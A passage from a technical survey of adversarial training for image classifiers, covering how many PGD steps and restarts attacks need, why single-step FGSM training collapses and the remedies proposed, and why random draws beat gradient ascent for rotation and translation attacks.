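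This is evidence that PGD reaches consistent local maxima, but it doesn't prove that PGD finds the global one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist, and only conjecture that gradient-based attacks will not find them. By the rank formula for random draws, if none of 100,000 restarts ends at a much higher loss, we can be 95% confident that the starting points from which PGD would reach one fill at most 0.003% of Δ. This rules out little, because in 3,072 dimensions even a cube that spans 99.6% of every colour value's range fills less than 0.003% of Δ.

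Restarts can still matter in an evaluation, because an image counts as an error if any one of the searches succeeds. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was 93.2% accurate under PGD with 40 steps and one start. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy to 91.8%, while 20 starts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%. With 20 starts of 100 steps each, accuracy fell to 89.3%, so 50 times as much computation found errors on another 3.9% of the test images. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the loss can curve more within the allowed region. For CIFAR-10, they found no other setting significantly stronger than 20 steps of size 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

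### When one step provably finds an error

Bubeck and colleagues explain why a network might be nearly linear over the distances that matter. They study a network with one hidden layer of k neurons and random weights,

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x)

where ψ is the activation function, each a_ℓ is randomly +1 or −1, and each weight vector w_ℓ has a length of about 1. The input x has d coordinates and length √d, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The argument has four steps:

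1. The output f(x) is of constant size, meaning that it doesn't grow with d.
2. The gradient of f also has a length of constant size.
3. For a smooth activation function, the curvature is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.
4. One gradient step of constant length is then enough to flip the sign of f, and it is about √d times shorter than the input.

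All of this holds with high probability over the random weights. For smooth activations, the number of neurons must grow more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU units, the proof also needs k to be larger than d by a factor of about log²d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a broader class of activations as d goes to infinity.

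In "lazy" training, a network has so many neurons that it can fit the data while each neuron's weights stay close to their random initial values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah et al., 2022) considers two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons in which no neuron's weight vector has moved further than a constant times 1/√m. It proves that, for a given input, a single gradient step of relative size about 1/√d flips the prediction of all such networks with high probability. The result holds for any training algorithm, so adversarial training can't produce a robust network without leaving the lazy regime.

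The theorem requires the network's width m to lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24), where d is the input dimension. If the constant were 1, no width would satisfy both bounds until d reached about 3 million, far more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. However, Wang and colleagues also found the predicted pattern outside this range. They trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell zeros from ones, using MNIST images shrunk to between 25 and 784 pixels, and the smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction was roughly proportional to 1/√d.

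When they adversarially trained networks with 1,000 neurons and confined the weights to the lazy regime, robust accuracy fell sharply once perturbations exceeded about 5/√d of the image's length, or 18% for a full-size image. But when they let the weights move slightly further than about 25/√m, networks could resist PGD completely at a perturbation size of 20%. One step is thus a reasonable search near a random initialisation, but training can make the search harder. Even where the theorems apply, they show only that one step finds an error, which may not be the worst case.

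### How long real networks hold out

Most errors that PGD finds on real networks appear within a few steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) attacked an ImageNet classifier that had not been adversarially trained, using ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4. The median number of steps to an error was three. The paper then attacked 12 robust networks with up to 1,000 steps per image. Among the images where PGD succeeded, the median was still two or three steps, although a few images took far longer.

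*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) shows a wider spread in the number of steps needed to cause an error, using a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1. A network with ordinary training typically failed after the first step. A network trained against perturbations of up to 0.1 failed early on some images and late on others, while one trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

More steps often can't help the attack on images that survive the first few dozen. PGD with a fixed step size may return to an earlier point and then repeat the same moves forever, as in the sequence 4, 6, 4, 6 above. Doldo and colleagues stop the search when this happens, which saved about 90% of the steps on four of their five ImageNet networks without changing the measured accuracy. On seven CIFAR networks, raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage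 points. Keeping the 500-step limit but jumping to a new random start whenever a cycle began lowered it by at most 0.34 points.

An inner adversary must keep increasing the loss after the label has flipped, so the median of two or three steps doesn't show how many steps training needs.

### More dimensions help the gradient

Adding dimensions helps gradient ascent more than random sampling. In the linear model with equal weights, going from 3 colour values to 3,072 multiplies the maximum rise in loss, which one gradient step achieves, by 1,024, but multiplies the typical effect of a random draw by only 32. In *RAID*, PGD with well-chosen step sizes fooled detectors 64.8% to 86.8% of the time, while random noise with the same limit per pixel value did so 9.8% to 15.9% of the time.

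Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how gradient ascent suffers when it can search only some of the dimensions. An ImageNet photograph in their experiment has 150,528 colour values. They let PGD change a random subset of these and recorded how often it fooled a standard classifier on 10,000 photographs. The success rate dropped substantially only when PGD had access to less than about 10% of the values. It depended almost entirely on one quantity,

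ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where dim X is the number of input dimensions, dim V is the number that PGD may search, and p identifies the measure of perturbation size. A limit on each colour value corresponds to p = ∞ and q = 1. In that case, changing a tenth of the colour values by up to 8 is about as effective as changing all of them by up to 0.8. For Euclidean length, p and q are both 2, so access to a tenth of the dimensions reduces the effective budget only to about a third.

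The formula follows from a linear model. If each colour value can change by at most ε, the best attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute weights it can reach. On average, a random tenth of the weights accounts for a tenth of the total absolute weight. Godfrey and colleagues found the same scaling for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which supports the view that these networks behave almost linearly at the scale of the attacks.

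*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) proves related results for random k-dimensional subspaces, whose directions can mix all the pixels. As in Fawzi and colleagues' result for linear classifiers, restricting the attacker to such a subspace multiplies its effective Euclidean budget by about √(k/d). For a linear classifier on Gaussian data with 3,072 dimensions, an attacker restricted to a random subspace of about 55 dimensions can flip the classification of 68% of the inputs in one class, using perturbations about 13% as long as a typical input.

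For a curved loss, their guarantee holds only up to a budget of αβ/L. Here α is the share of the gradient's length that the subspace captures, β is a lower limit on that length for most inputs, and L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes. Restricting the search lowers α, so the proof allows less curvature at a given budget. In tests on a fully trained network that distinguished zeros from eights, PGD in random subspaces succeeded at least as often as the theory predicted.

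A subspace chosen from the model's gradients can be much more useful than a random one. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradients for 1,000 images and took the single direction that accounted for most of their variation. The share of other images misclassified when perturbed along this direction rose rapidly with the budget. Gradient ascent can thus succeed in very few dimensions if the model's gradients point along them.

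### Current step counts, and what more training steps buy

Ten steps are now standard for training on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, call this common practice and use steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. They estimate that each update takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, slightly less than the factor of 11 obtained by counting passes. *TAET* (2025), which studies data sets where some classes have far fewer images than others, uses the same settings for every method it compares. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* trains with 20 steps of 0.25ε.

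Evaluations vary more in how many steps and restarts they use. *MemLoss* (2025) uses 40 steps and 5 restarts on CIFAR-10, and found that adding steps or restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that robust accuracy stopped falling at around 20 steps with a smaller perturbation limit of ε = 2/255. Doldo and colleagues follow older advice to use at least 1,000 steps.

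A plateau shows that one search has stopped improving, but a different search may still find more errors. Many researchers therefore also report accuracy under AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size and maximise different losses, and one of the others, Square Attack, uses no gradients. On a set of skin images, the network from *TAET* was 29.3% accurate under 20 steps of PGD and 28.8% under 100, but only 21.7% under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar gap for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a single-step adversary, which scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. However, Bartoldson and colleagues note that their 40-step attack, which maximises a loss other than cross-entropy, usually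 gives accuracies only about one point above AutoAttack's.

Using more gradient steps during training can raise robust accuracy a lot at first. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, *TAET* reports that going from 5 steps to 10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 31.2%. One pass through the data took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, so each extra step added about 6 seconds. The 11-point gain comes from one training method on one unusual data set, so it may not be as large elsewhere.

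Longer inner searches explain little of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2017. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues had 74% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps for the inner adversary, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 10. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a different training loss, a larger network and 300 million synthetic images.

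## What goes wrong when gradient ascent is cut to one step?

Training against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, requires less than a fifth of the compute of training against ten-step PGD. But plain FGSM training often leads to catastrophic overfitting, where partway through training the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack it trains on.

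Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure in *Fast is better than free*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and let the adversary change each colour value by up to 8/255. FGSM training took 12 minutes and produced a network with 85.2% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 0.0% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Training with seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% accuracy under the same attack.

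A single step can search well until shortly before the collapse. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a network with FGSM and compared the losses that FGSM and PGD found during training. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

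### How the loss surface bends

FGSM does not compare the loss at the end of its step with the loss at the start. Training can therefore lower the loss at the end of the step either by flattening the loss over the whole of Δ, which makes the network robust, or by bending the loss so that it rises along the way and falls again before the step ends.

Suppose the loss in the earlier overshooting example curves slightly more, so that moving every colour value by δ in the FGSM direction raises the loss by δ − δ²/8. The increase peaks at 2 when δ = 4 and returns to zero at δ = 8. With ε = 8, FGSM therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The weight update then corrects little more than it would on the unaltered image, so training effectively continues on clean data. PGD with steps of 2 would reach the peak in two steps.

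Collapsed networks have loss surfaces of this kind. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM steps of other sizes to attack a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found that the loss of a collapsing network was highest in the middle of the allowed range. This distortion appeared first in the 10% of training images with the largest gradients. Networks trained on subsets with large gradients also collapsed at smaller step sizes than networks trained on other subsets.

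### A collapse observed batch by batch

Training logs usually record robustness once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how the collapse unfolds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Each save also included a moving average of the weights over roughly the previous 2,000 batches, with recent batches counting more. The network was a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, and ε was 8/255.

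All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a further run with weights saved every 25 batches, the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The table compares the last robust weights with those from 100 batches later.

| Measurement | Last robust weights | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
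| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when two attacks move an image in the same direction and 0 when their directions are perpendicular. After the collapse, the direction of the FGSM step was unrelated to that of PGD. The cosine began to fall, from 0.79 to 0.32, 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, but measuring it once per epoch would miss this warning.

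Adding two steps to the attack did not reveal the network's weakness. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, but PGD with ten steps broke the network. Two steps were enough to reach the peak in the one-dimensional example. Pan suggests that a real network can become so confident that the loss is almost flat around each image, a case of gradient masking in which short attacks fail but longer ones still succeed.

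Images lost their robustness at different times. About 16% of those that were robust at the start became fragile at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images that the network had classified correctly by only a narrow margin. In a second, independently trained network, images lost their robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

Pan then mixed the averaged weights with the current ones in varying proportions, recomputed the training attack for each mixture, and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD. For the pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD accuracy between the averaged and the current weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the FGSM training loss barely reflects the loss of robustness, so minimizing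 it does not push the network to recover.

However, the training loss may be less flat than it seems. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the right class at 64% instead of 100%. With ten classes, the smoothed loss ranges from 1.44 for a perfect prediction to 2.30 for a uniform guess. If Pan measured this loss, a band of 7.5% on either side of 1.9 covers a third of that range.

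### Random starts

The first successful remedy was to take the gradient at a random point. Wong and colleagues drew a starting point η uniformly from Δ, took one step of size α from there and clipped the result:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇L(η)) )

Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 44.0% with α = 8/255 and reached 46.1% with α = 10/255. With α = 16/255, a step always carries each colour value to the edge of its range, and accuracy fell back to 0%. Wong and colleagues therefore suspected that plain FGSM fails because its perturbations all lie at the corners of Δ and so lack variety.

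Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and then moving each perturbation to a corner. The network was 50.6% accurate under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners does no harm if the search picks good ones. They proposed instead that random starts help by making perturbations shorter. After clipping, a random start with α = 10/255 changes a colour value by about 7.1/255 (as a root mean square), compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. With early stopping in both cases, plain FGSM with steps of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise reports no collapse with steps of 4/255.

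Random starts only postpone the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, random starts raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Even with a random start, the model can still collapse if training runs long enough. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

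A collapsing network can recover if it is briefly trained with a stronger attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used plain FGSM without random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and remained robust, whereas training with random starts and no PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches. This fits Pan's observation that the single-step loss does little to push the network back towards robustness, since a few batches of PGD provide that push.

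### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient changes within Δ, using the cosine between the gradient at the unaltered image and the gradient at a random point η:

cos( ∇L(0), ∇L(η) )

The cosine between the loss gradients at an input and at a randomly perturbed copy of it equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout Δ. This cosine fell sharply when FGSM training collapsed. GradAlign adds a penalty proportional to one minus the cosine. With the penalty, FGSM training avoided the collapse even at large ε and came close to ten-step PGD. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and only a few filters, so it does not require a deep network.

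GradAlign prevents the failure by keeping gradients aligned, which is strong evidence that a distorted gradient is part of the failure. But the penalty also restricts which weights the network can reach, so the experiment doesn't show that misalignment is the original cause. Training with the penalty also has to differentiate a gradient, and de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) report in *Make Some Noise* that it takes three times as much computation as plain FGSM. They also had to adjust the strength of the penalty for different networks and data sets, and found no competitive setting for a larger network on photographs of house numbers when ε was 6/255 or more.

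### Larger noise, and noise alone

De Jorge and colleagues achieved similar robustness with the same amount of computation as ordinary FGSM. Their method, N-FGSM, draws its noise from a range twice as wide as a random start does, so each colour value first moves by up to 2ε. It also doesn't clip the perturbation back into Δ after the gradient step, so a colour value can end up as far as 3ε from the original.

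This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts work by shortening the perturbation. N-FGSM is less prone to collapse than plain FGSM or a random start with clipping, even though its perturbations are longer. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, it changes a colour value by about 1.5ε, compared with 1ε for plain FGSM and 0.9ε for the clipped random start. Lengthening the gradient step without adding noise left robust accuracy at 0%. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% but a step of 1.5ε caused a collapse, so longer steps need more noise.

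Noise can't replace the gradient because it changes the loss much less. In the linear model with 3,072 equally weighted colour values, even N-FGSM's wider noise typically changes the loss by only about 2% of the maximum, while the gradient step that follows achieves the full maximum despite being slightly shorter. The noise varies the point at which the gradient is computed. Training then can't succeed by bending the loss along one predictable line from each image, because the next step starts from a different point.

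De Jorge and colleagues confirmed this by training with noise alone. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images much less than FGSM perturbations of similar size did, but it gave no significant robustness against larger attacks. They tried only single random perturbations, but the linear model suggests that keeping the worst of ten would still be much weaker than a gradient step. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by simplifying GradAlign step by step. It found that FGSM perturbations of both clean and noisy images may be enough to prevent the collapse without an alignment penalty.

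N-FGSM falls further behind ten-step PGD as ε grows, and de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise again to train at ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They also found that two-step PGD, with steps of ε/2, collapses at large ε, so the failure can occur with more than one step.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues try to stop the step before it passes the peak. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. If the loss is quadratic along p, it peaks at a step size of

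α* = α / (1 − p · g′ / ‖g‖₁)

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. In the example with a rise of δ − δ²/8, the slope is 1 at the start and −1 after a step of 8. The formula gives 8 / (1 + 1) = 4, which is exactly the peak. If the slope doesn't decrease along the step, there is no peak ahead, and the method uses the largest step it allows, 2ε.

The second gradient, g′, takes almost no extra computation. Training already runs a backward pass on the altered image to update the weights, and extending that pass by one layer gives g′. By then the current attack is over, so SORA averages the result with those from earlier batches and uses it for the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a small constant and starts from a random point. Finally, it moves each colour value by a random amount between 0 and α*.

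On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the largest allowed step almost throughout training, so the curvature correction made little difference. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer texture. SORA reached 35.5% accuracy there under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the three methods scored 18.6%, 15.5% and 0.0%, respectively. Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed across data sets. They also searched for better settings for the competing methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other data sets.

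The SORA paper attributes the method's success partly to the variety of its perturbations. In its ablation on PathMNIST, however, removing the random amounts lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based step size lowered it to 17.2%. The ablation kept the random starting point, so it doesn't show whether that source of variety matters.

Huang and colleagues adapted the step size to each image, taking smaller steps for images with large gradients. Their average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed step of 8/255 they compared it with, yet training did not collapse. Whether a step is too long therefore depends mainly on the curvature around the particular image.

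### Changing the loss and resetting the weights

Other methods keep a fast attack but change the training loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the usual loss with an upper bound that includes the squared difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered image. Minimising this bound smooths the loss surface and improves the robustness of several fast training methods. However, the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack returns, so it doesn't guarantee anything about worse perturbations that the attack missed.

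Pan combines penalties of this type with a rule for replacing the weights when accuracy drops. The attack is a single gradient step from a random start, and two terms in the loss penalise differences between the model's outputs on unaltered and altered images. After every epoch, Pan runs ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy on the attacked images is more than 8 percentage points below its best so far, the current weights are replaced with their moving average. The check adds no computation compared with similar methods, which already use it to choose the final weights.

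Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs without the rule collapsed and scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack, while all four runs with it avoided collapse and averaged 50.45%. The threshold needs care because, on one run, a limit of 8 points led to 50.6%, but a limit of 10 triggered the reset an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%. Four successes are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. In one run without the rule, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high even as robustness on the test set disappeared, and the rule could not have caught that failure.

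*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) provides the most even comparison of computing requirements. It covers over twenty methods, all trained with the same networks, schedules and data, using ε = 8/255. The table gives its results for some of these methods, along with results for Pan's method from his own paper, which follows the same protocol. Free adversarial training reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. NuAT penalises differences between outputs across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training.

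| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Training time on CIFAR-10 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 32 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34% | 21.76% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 94 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 49 |
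| Penalties with resets (Pan) | 50.45% | 27.15% | 63 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the protocol keeps the weights that did best under PGD on held-out images, and those weights can be from before a collapse. On CIFAR-10, Pan's method matches multi-step training and takes a little over half as long, while LIET comes within half a point of multi-step training and takes 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet, Pan's method scored 20.47%, compared with 19.77% for multi-step training.

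The resets explain only part of Pan's results. They occurred in one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none of the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, where the gains came from the penalties. The penalties needed different strengths on different data sets. At its CIFAR-10 strength, the batch-wide penalty reduced AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.2%.

Weight averaging also helps multi-step training. Pan and Yao's PGD network scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10 without it, about six points lower than with it. That difference is much larger than the gap between the best single-step methods and multi-step PGD, so a single-step method with averaging can easily look better than PGD without it.

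Some single-step methods also give inconsistent results from one run to the next. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and one method that penalises curvature had a standard deviation of 25. Others save time by using more memory. The method from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* starts each attack from perturbations computed in earlier epochs and needed 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM.

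All these comparisons use perturbations of up to 8/255, and single-step training works less well with larger ones. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, while ten-step PGD reached 30.7%.

### Degraded attack, trigger or drift?

The most common explanation for the collapse in robustness is that the attack degrades during training. Curvature in the loss makes the single step miss high-loss perturbations, and training on the weaker ones allows more curvature, which weakens the attack further. Several results support this explanation. The FGSM and PGD directions diverge before robustness drops, GradAlign prevents the collapse by keeping gradients consistent, and SORA loses most of its benefit without its curvature-based step size.

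Accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unaltered images, as Teymourian and colleagues observed. A degraded attack doesn't fully explain this, because an attack that has merely stopped working should leave accuracy unchanged. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the perturbation has become a trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, which the network learns to use. They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later controls the network's prediction.

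To test the idea, they added a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. FGSM training with a random start then no longer collapsed, and its final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34.0% instead of 0.0%. The strong result for LIET, which removes label information, is also consistent with the idea. However, Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart in a stable network and overlapped completely in a collapsed one. We would expect the opposite if perturbations act as labels, unless the informative part of each perturbation is too small to show up in their measure of overlap.

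A more direct test would be to compute an FGSM perturbation for a photograph of a cat and add it to a photograph of a lorry. If the perturbation is a trigger, a collapsed network should become more likely to classify the lorry as a cat. If the step has only overshot a peak in the loss around the cat photograph, there is no reason to expect this.

Pan attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. The training loss is nearly flat in the direction of the collapse, so random variation between batches can carry the weights away from the robust region. Averaging the weights cancels much of this movement. Some of his controls also suggest that the weights themselves matter. Resetting them at a fixed epoch, without measuring robustness, rescued a run that would otherwise have collapsed, and that run scored 49.99%. When a warning triggered a change in the loss instead of a reset, the run ended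 at 7.1%.

The claim that the drift is random is less convincing. Pan argues informally that the average suppresses undirected drift almost completely. But averaging the whole path of a pure random walk reduces the expected squared distance from the start only to a third, and a moving average mostly lags behind the walk. Only about 5% of Pan's average comes from the most recent 100 batches, so it would remain robust for a while after a sudden collapse, whatever the cause. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven it survived to the end of training. The average also eventually collapsed in all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could analyse.

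With plain FGSM, something seems to push the weights towards collapse. All three of Pan's runs collapsed within three epochs of one another, which would be surprising if the weights were drifting at random. Resets also failed to fix plain FGSM training, which scored only 38.3% with them. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias that drags the average along. Random drift is more plausible for Pan's own method, where only half of the unguarded runs collapsed. Restarting training many times from the same robust weights, with the images in a different order each time, would help distinguish the two explanations. Random drift should produce collapses at widely scattered times and leave some runs without a collapse, while a steady push should make nearly all of them collapse at about the same point.

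## Which search finds higher losses over rotations, translations and poses?

When an adversary may only rotate and translate an image, taking the worst of ten random draws (worst-of-10) finds more errors than 200 steps of gradient ascent from one random start. In pixel space, gradient ascent finds more. But ten draws miss many errors that a grid search finds, so a network that looks fairly robust under worst-of-10 can fail on most images under grid search.

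### Three attacks on the same networks

The main evidence comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who attacked fixed networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rotations were again limited to 30° and translations to 3 pixels, or 24 pixels for the larger ImageNet photographs. They compared worst-of-10, the 775-point grid and 200 steps of gradient ascent. The table shows accuracy under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

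| Network | Unaltered images | One random draw | Gradient ascent | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against PGD in pixel space | 80.2% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
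| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Engstrom and colleagues found that the grid was the strongest attack on all 13 networks they tested and gradient ascent the weakest, although gradient ascent used far more computation than worst-of-10. Its 200 steps take 200 forward and 200 backward passes through the network, while worst-of-10 takes ten forward passes.

Gradient ascent began at a random rotation and shift, so the column for one random draw shows roughly how accurate each network was before the climb. On ImageNet, 200 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 1.8 points higher after the climb than at a random point, though a working climb should raise the loss and turn some right answers into wrong ones. The fixed steps may have overshot narrow peaks, or the attack may have had some defect, so a better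 implementation of gradient ascent might do better. On the network trained against PGD in pixel space, the climb lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 33.2%, but ten random draws still did better.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) also found gradient ascent to be a weak attack. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks was 91.8% accurate on unaltered images, 89.9% under gradient ascent and 69.7% under the grid. However, the gradient ascent it describes for training takes only five steps, with a step size of 0.3 for the angle. If the attack used the same settings, and each step turned the image by 0.3°, it could turn the image only 1.5° from its random starting angle, which would make it little more than a single random draw.

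Rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, so in all these tests the network may fail because the object is no longer in view. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by training networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network then scored 25.5% under worst-of-10 and 6.6% under the grid, only slightly better than before. On ImageNet, the bordered version scored 29.5% and 15.4%, worse than the original.

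### Why the climb stalls

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against rotation angle and horizontal shift. The surfaces had many local maxima with low losses, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches first. MNIST images had fewer such maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow. An ImageNet network could misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one, and misclassify it again at a still larger one.

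The loss surface is probably rugged in part because the allowed changes are large. A 30° turn moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph by nearly 12 pixels, which changes most of the colour values by much more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. The loss is often close to linear over the small changes allowed in pixel noise, but there is no reason to expect this over such large changes. Without near-linearity, the gradient at one angle gives little information about the loss 20° away.

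Gradient ascent gets stuck at a low local maximum more easily when it has only three parameters to change. The loss falls in every direction from a local maximum, so a single uphill direction is enough to continue the ascent. Suppose the gradient is zero at some point and the loss is equally likely to curve up or down along each of D independent directions. The point is then a local maximum with probability 2^(−D), which is one in eight for three parameters and practically zero for 3,072 colour values. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real curvatures are not independent and many colour values stop at the edge of their range instead of at a flat point.

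The heights of the peaks also matter. In pixel space, Mądry and colleagues found that 100,000 climbs from different starts ended at similar losses, so it made little difference which peak a climb reached. This may be because thousands of small contributions to the loss average out. With only three parameters, there is much less averaging, and the loss surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted have peaks of very different heights.

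Gradient ascent does badly over rotations and translations because the loss surface has many low local maxima and, with so few dimensions, few ways around them. Having few dimensions does not hurt gradient ascent if the loss is smooth. In pixel space, a single direction taken from a network's own gradients can be enough for a successful attack.

### Ten draws against one long climb

A one-dimensional example shows how this favours random draws. The adversary may rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction, and the loss over this 60° range has ten triangular peaks, each 6° wide. Nine peaks reach a loss of 1 and one reaches 5.

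Gradient ascent climbs whichever peak it starts on. It ends at a loss of 1 in 90% of runs and averages 1.4, however many steps it takes. Ten random draws have a 65% chance of landing on the tall peak at least once. They rarely hit its top, but the best of the ten has an average loss of about 2.2, and in 57% of attempts it exceeds 1, the loss gradient ascent usually reaches.

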